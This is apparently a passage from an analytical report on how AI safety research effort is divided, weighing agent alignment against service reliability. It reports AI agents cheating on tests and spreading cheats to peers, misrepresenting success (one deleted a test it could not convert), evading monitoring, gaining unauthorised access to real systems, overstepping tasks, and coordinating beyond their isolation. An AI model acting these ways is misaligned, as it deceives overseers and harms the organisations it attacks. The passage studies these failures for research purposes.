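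A company that tested these agents one at a time would have found most of them reliable. Researchers on systems of agents have warned about this sort of failure, which weakens the hope that separate components make separate mistakes. As a rough guide, suppose that k honest agents see each cheat and 44% of them copy it. Each cheat then leads to 0.44 × k more, so cheating grows once three or more honest agents see each case. The real threshold may be higher, because some of Vaid's agents may have had several cheating neighbours. The estimate still suggests limiting which agents can see each other's work, and removing rejected work from the shared record instead of just labelling it.

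In the part of the experiments where a third of agents cheated without any example to copy, Vaid had told them that work passing the visible tests is accepted, which an agent could reasonably take as permission. Much of the spread may also be ordinary imitation, which is useful when teammates' work is good. Neither explanation requires any agent to have a lasting goal. The results therefore mostly support the reading that people specified the task badly, and they also show that a group can turn a small flaw in specification into a large one.

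An incident from July 2026 is harder to explain that way. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation cooperated and achieved things none could have achieved alone, partly because some risked failing their own task to learn something for the group.

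An agent that cares only about its own score wouldn't normally take such a risk. The agent might have expected to gain from what the others found, which would still be a bounded motive. Or it might have adopted the group's aim as its own, at least for a while. Either way, giving each agent a bounded task didn't keep the group's behaviour within bounds. METR describes a single incident and not a controlled experiment, so we can't tell from it how common this is.

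### When the test is the problem

Some alarming behaviour is due more to the test than to the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The same outside partner built all four tests and told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe.

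The models acted on false information, so these cases are weak evidence of bad goals. How weak depends on whether the models had signs that the systems were real and how they responded to those signs. The cases also give good evidence that testing itself can do harm. The obvious response is better test infrastructure, which is part of service reliability.

Data from ordinary use avoids this difficulty. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions, or roughly 170, and severely evaded monitoring in about the same number. One agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. Nobody designed these tasks to tempt an agent, so a poor test can't explain the behaviour, though vague requests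 from users may account for some cases.

Users complain more about agents that do too much than about agents that cheat. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports, which an AI classifier sorted into overlapping categories, labelling 43.4% as overeagerness and 6.0% as reward hacking. The reports are unverified, and people are more likely to post about visible damage than about cheating, which they may not notice. But overeagerness is a direct problem for the services model because a service is supposed to stay within its task. Agents that overstep usually seem to be trying to help, so this looks like a failure to specify or learn the task's limits rather than a hidden goal.

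### How much of the work is the same

On the evidence so far, making services reliable already includes a good part of alignment work. Researchers in both reliability and alignment have to work out why a model breaks a rule it can state, how training on flawed rewards changes behaviour in other settings, and how to detect cheating that a judge would miss. If a laboratory moved people from alignment to reliability, many of them would run the same experiments.

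Reliability work and alignment work only partly overlap. Deciding which agents may see each other's results, setting budgets and restoring saved states are useful even if nobody understands what a model has learned. The theory of how an ideal agent would guard its goals or resist shutdown, meanwhile, does little to help a company whose coding agent deletes the wrong file. The services model is therefore a stronger reason to move effort from that theory to experiments on trained models than to move it away from alignment as a whole.

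Better evidence of lasting goals could change that. A useful experiment would give a model a series of bounded tasks in which cheating on the first makes it easier to cheat on later ones but worsens the model's result on the first. A model with only a habit of taking shortcuts would probably not cheat on the first task. If models from ordinary training regularly did, developers could no longer treat each task as a separate service, however carefully they had bounded it.

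## How safety researchers divide their effort in practice

Safety research can be counted by people or by publications, and the two counts can give very different impressions. The fullest recent count is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in an annual series. It sorts about 800 links from a year of alignment papers, forum posts and Twitter into research agendas, and estimates how many people work on some of those agendas.

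One of these agendas, "iterative alignment", is the everyday work of training a model to give better answers. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time people do this "in some sense", mostly in the teams that finish models for release, but it lists 18 publications. For weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, the review's website estimates 2 to 20 people, and the review lists 4 publications. Iterative alignment is thus 4.5 times as large by number of publications, but at least 25 times as large by estimated headcount.

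Safety researchers probably put much of their effort into work that is close to product development and rarely leads to a paper. This work is also hard to classify, because a team that trains a model not to mislead its users is doing both alignment and reliability work.

### A rough sorting of the publications

The table below sorts Arb's agendas into the services model's four kinds of work. Arb doesn't use these categories, so the sorting is this report's own judgement. The table covers 772 listed outputs and leaves out Arb's separate lists for individual companies.

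| Kind of work | Agendas, with number of outputs | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Theory of agents and of accepting correction (65), model values and character (64), tests for deception, scheming and related abilities (48), supervising stronger models (25), goal robustness (23), brain-like AI (6) | 231 | 30% |
| Service reliability | Attacks on current models to find faults (57), control, monitoring and safeguards (45), several AI systems together (24), guaranteed-safe AI (5), defence against poisoned data (3) | 134 | 17% |
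| Governance of use | Removing dangerous knowledge (18), tests for weapons knowledge (6), making open models harder to misuse (5), filtering training data (4) | 33 | 4% |
| Prevention | Scientist AI (2) | 2 | under 1% |
| More than one kind | Interpretability (202), general tests of ability (52), iterative alignment and similar methods (43), aligning AI with groups and institutions (38), other tests (20), other work on data (17) | 372 | 48% |

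Nearly half of the outputs fit more than one kind of work, and interpretability alone accounts for 26% of all outputs. If all of it counts as agent alignment, that category rises to 56%. If it all counts as service reliability, that category leads agent alignment by 44% to 30%. Either choice is defensible, since Drexler also wanted engineers to look inside components to find out what knowledge they contain. Smaller entries are also open to dispute. For example, Arb lists the purpose of safeguards as both monitoring misuse and limiting harm from a flawed model, so they could also go under governance of use.

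Arb left out misuse, policy, resilience and most work on restraining capabilities, so its low figures for governance and prevention are weak evidence of how much work the field does in those areas. The reviewers also spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information. A commenter from AE Studio pointed out that the three titles listed for the company's work seemed to have been made up by an AI, though the links were correct.

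Counts of company papers have similar problems. Delaney, Guest and Williams, in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), found 80 papers on safe AI development from January 2022 to July 2024 and gave each a single category, even if it fitted several. They couldn't count unpublished work, and there may be a lot of it because companies don't want to help their competitors. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) puts safety and reliability at 16% of corporate papers and 12% of academic ones. These figures are useful for comparing companies with universities, but they combine safety with reliability, which someone interested in the services model would most want to separate.

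### What researchers say should come first

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked researchers directly. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 people to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. About half were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or for non-profit organisations. They rated only areas they knew, on two scales from 1 to 5:

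- Importance is how far they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- Tractability is how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score. The next table sorts their top fifteen areas the same way as Arb's agendas, with each area's rank in brackets.

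| Kind of work | Areas in the top fifteen |
|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion (3) |
| Service reliability | Monitoring AI agents (4), measuring multi-agent systems (7), multi-agent security (8), safety of multi-agent interactions (11), evaluation methods (14), control of untrusted models (15) |
| Governance of use | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (2), tests of hacking ability (5), estimating cyber threats (9) |
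| Prevention | None |
| More than one kind | Forecasting new abilities (1), finding hidden abilities (6), conflicts between values (10), how language models reason (12), applying interpretability (13) |

Service reliability ranks well in the survey, and half of its entries concern groups of AI systems. Every multi-agent area ranked in the top 30. But in Arb's count for the same year, theory and tools for multiple AI systems make up only 3% of outputs. This gap is some evidence that multi-agent research, which is central to the services model, gets less work than specialists think it deserves.

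These ratings aren't strong evidence, because only six or seven people rated each multi-agent area. O'Brien and colleagues found most of their experts by looking up who had written the key papers in each area, and people tend to think well of their own subject. The exact ranks are even less reliable. Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, its score would have dropped from 21.25 to 19.8, and it would have come third. Two of the top fifteen areas also score below 4 on tractability, the minimum that O'Brien and colleagues say they required.

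Agent alignment may do badly because of how the survey defines promise. Paul Christiano's amplification scored 4.0 for importance but only 3.2 for tractability. Research on getting a model to reveal what it knows scored 4.25 and 3.25. Respondents thought both problems mattered but doubted that $10 million would do much about them in two years. Someone who considers unified agents the main danger could give these answers. Tractability also matters a great deal in the earlier break-even calculation, but there it means how much risk the research removes, and measurable progress within two years may not predict that.

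*Introducing AI Security Priorities*, from the AI security company Irregular, shows the same tension. Its most cost-effective priorities are basic measures such as shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response. Its most important priorities tend to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research, and many are among the hardest to carry out.

Other well-known statements of priorities don't help much with the division of effort. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference where AI scientists from several parts of the world tried to identify what the field should study. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither it nor the 2025 International AI Safety Report ranks research directions.

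### Beliefs, employers and money

O'Brien and colleagues asked about importance and tractability, and Arb counted work. Neither recorded what kind of AI people expect, so any link between accepting the services model and choosing a research topic is an inference.

The counts above don't show why researchers chose their projects. Someone who spends the year building monitors for coding agents may accept Drexler's forecast, may expect dangerous unified agents within three years and see monitoring as the only defence that will be ready in time, or may work for a company whose customers are complaining about deleted files. A better survey would ask researchers how likely they think it is that bounded services will still do most of the important work once AI exceeds human ability, and then how they would divide a hundred researchers among research areas if no employer or funder had a say.

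How safety researchers divide their effort probably depends a good deal on who employs them. Most of the AI industry pays for iterative alignment, because a company can't sell a model that ignores its users. But O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers may underinvest in finding hidden dangerous abilities, since understating what a model can do can help its developer meet a regulatory standard.

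Outside the companies, a few funders have a lot of influence. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy asked for proposals in 21 areas of safety research, on which it wanted to spend $40 million. It had already given $25 million for tests of how well AI agents do realistic tasks. In a small field, grants this large can change what researchers work on even if nobody's view of the services model changes.

Ease of measurement also affects what researchers work on. Arb Research admits that its review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that people can write papers about. In the expert survey, the five areas respondents agreed on most all concern evaluation, monitoring or detection. It's easier to agree that a better test would be useful than to agree on how to change an AI system's goals.

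### Resilience

Dividing research between agents and services may also leave out work that matters more than either. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for a broad range of defences, of which alignment is only one. They consider the most neglected to be resilience, roughly society's ability to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend only on aligning models or keeping them away from dangerous people.

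This is quite close to Drexler's plan to prepare defences in advance, but their reasons are different. They think people and organisations change more slowly than AI does, and that this determines how fast AI transforms society. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want researchers to study how institutions could test drugs faster, rather than ignore the delay or treat it as permanent.

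Kapoor and colleagues give no count to support calling resilience "most neglected", and they make the claim while announcing a new organisation that will work on resilience. The counts above can't test the claim because Arb left out resilience, and O'Brien and colleagues left out governance and social questions. A proper count would also be difficult. A hospital that practises working without its computers makes society more resilient, but its staff wouldn't call that AI safety research. Resilience could also receive more money than alignment and still fall further short of what people need.

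### Automated research on measurable failures

AI agents can now do some safety research, which may change where human researchers are most useful.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten faults to reduce in small open models, one at a time. The process works like this:

1. Four agents survey what people have already tried.
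2. Five other agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, work in parallel. Each proposes a training method and writes a short paper about it before seeing any results.
3. An AI monitor reads the code. It rejects methods that use test data or copy answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about half an hour. A separate program scores the result and rejects it if the model has become clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.
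5. The agents read one another's results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

Chen and colleagues score a method on each test by how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result it closes. They then take the geometric mean over three to five tests, so a method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third scores zero. This pushes agents to fix the fault itself instead of learning to pass one test. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test that the agents never saw.

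For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At $4 an hour per agent, a team of five costs about $130 for that time, not counting training, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and then revise them. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it includes some luck. If all 150 were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it really was. Perhaps more telling, 30 runs in which agents started from a human idea did no better than 30 runs in which they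 chose their own direction.

At least six of the ten faults are ordinary reliability problems: unsupported claims, hidden uncertainty, flattery, social bias, privacy leaks, and obeying instructions planted in a document. The list also includes deception and power seeking, but the tests measure what a small model does in a given situation, not whether it has a lasting goal.

A further experiment came closer to real model development. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score on that same audit, which covered only the ten faults.

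### Judging research proposals

Agents do much worse when they have no test to check whether they have succeeded. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, asked AI models which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers rated them, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and clearly preferred one proposal.

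The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With 92 pairs, a model that only guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 barely beat chance and no other model clearly did. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, which suggests some real ability.

The human standard is also unreliable. Before the discussions and the selection of confident ratings, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. A commenter on the announcement of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Some disagreements came from misreading, but more came from different expectations about how AI will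 behave or different views of what makes research valuable, which also divide people over the services model.

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote.

### Whether people should move to the hard problems

There is a good case for moving some researchers from well-measured problems to open-ended ones. If an agent can find a decent fix for a well-measured fault overnight, a researcher who spends months looking for another fix adds little. This holds even if AI also gets better at open-ended research, as long as its advantage over people is smaller there and there isn't enough computing power to automate everything.

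But the agents depend on people to measure the faults. When Chen and colleagues let agents improve results on only one test, the gains didn't generalise. New or rare faults may have no test at all. A good test lets agents work cheaply on a problem that only people could work on before, so building one may be among the most valuable things a researcher can do. AISI is asking for this kind of work in its Alignment Project, including benchmarks for tasks like research advice that have no single correct answer.

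Some faults will remain slow to study even with a good test. In 48 hours, an agent can do at most 96 half-hour training runs, but it can observe a fault only once if the fault takes two days of an AI system's work to appear. Likely examples are agents drifting from their task over months and groups of services slowly beginning to act together.

People also have to keep checking the automated work. Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in case it scored better by chance. They warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a danger that doesn't require cheating. Many alignment research tasks are hard to supervise, and automated work on them may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers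 would then be wrongly confident that they had aligned the next system.

That is a reason to put experienced people on the hard problems, but it doesn't mean they will do well there. If researchers agree about proposals only slightly more often than chance, a laboratory that moves fifty of them to open-ended questions could waste much of their time. In the *TASTE* study, agreement rose to 68% for judgements that researchers still felt strongly about after discussing them. Laboratories could use similar discussions when choosing projects, and record which judgements turn out to be right.

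Agents will probably take over work on the reliability of individual services first, because many faults in those services are easy to test for. This weakens the case for moving human researchers from agent alignment to service reliability, which someone who accepts the services model might otherwise want to do. People would then be more useful studying how large groups of services behave over long periods, how institutions should use them, and whether any of them are acquiring lasting goals, which is a central question of agent alignment.
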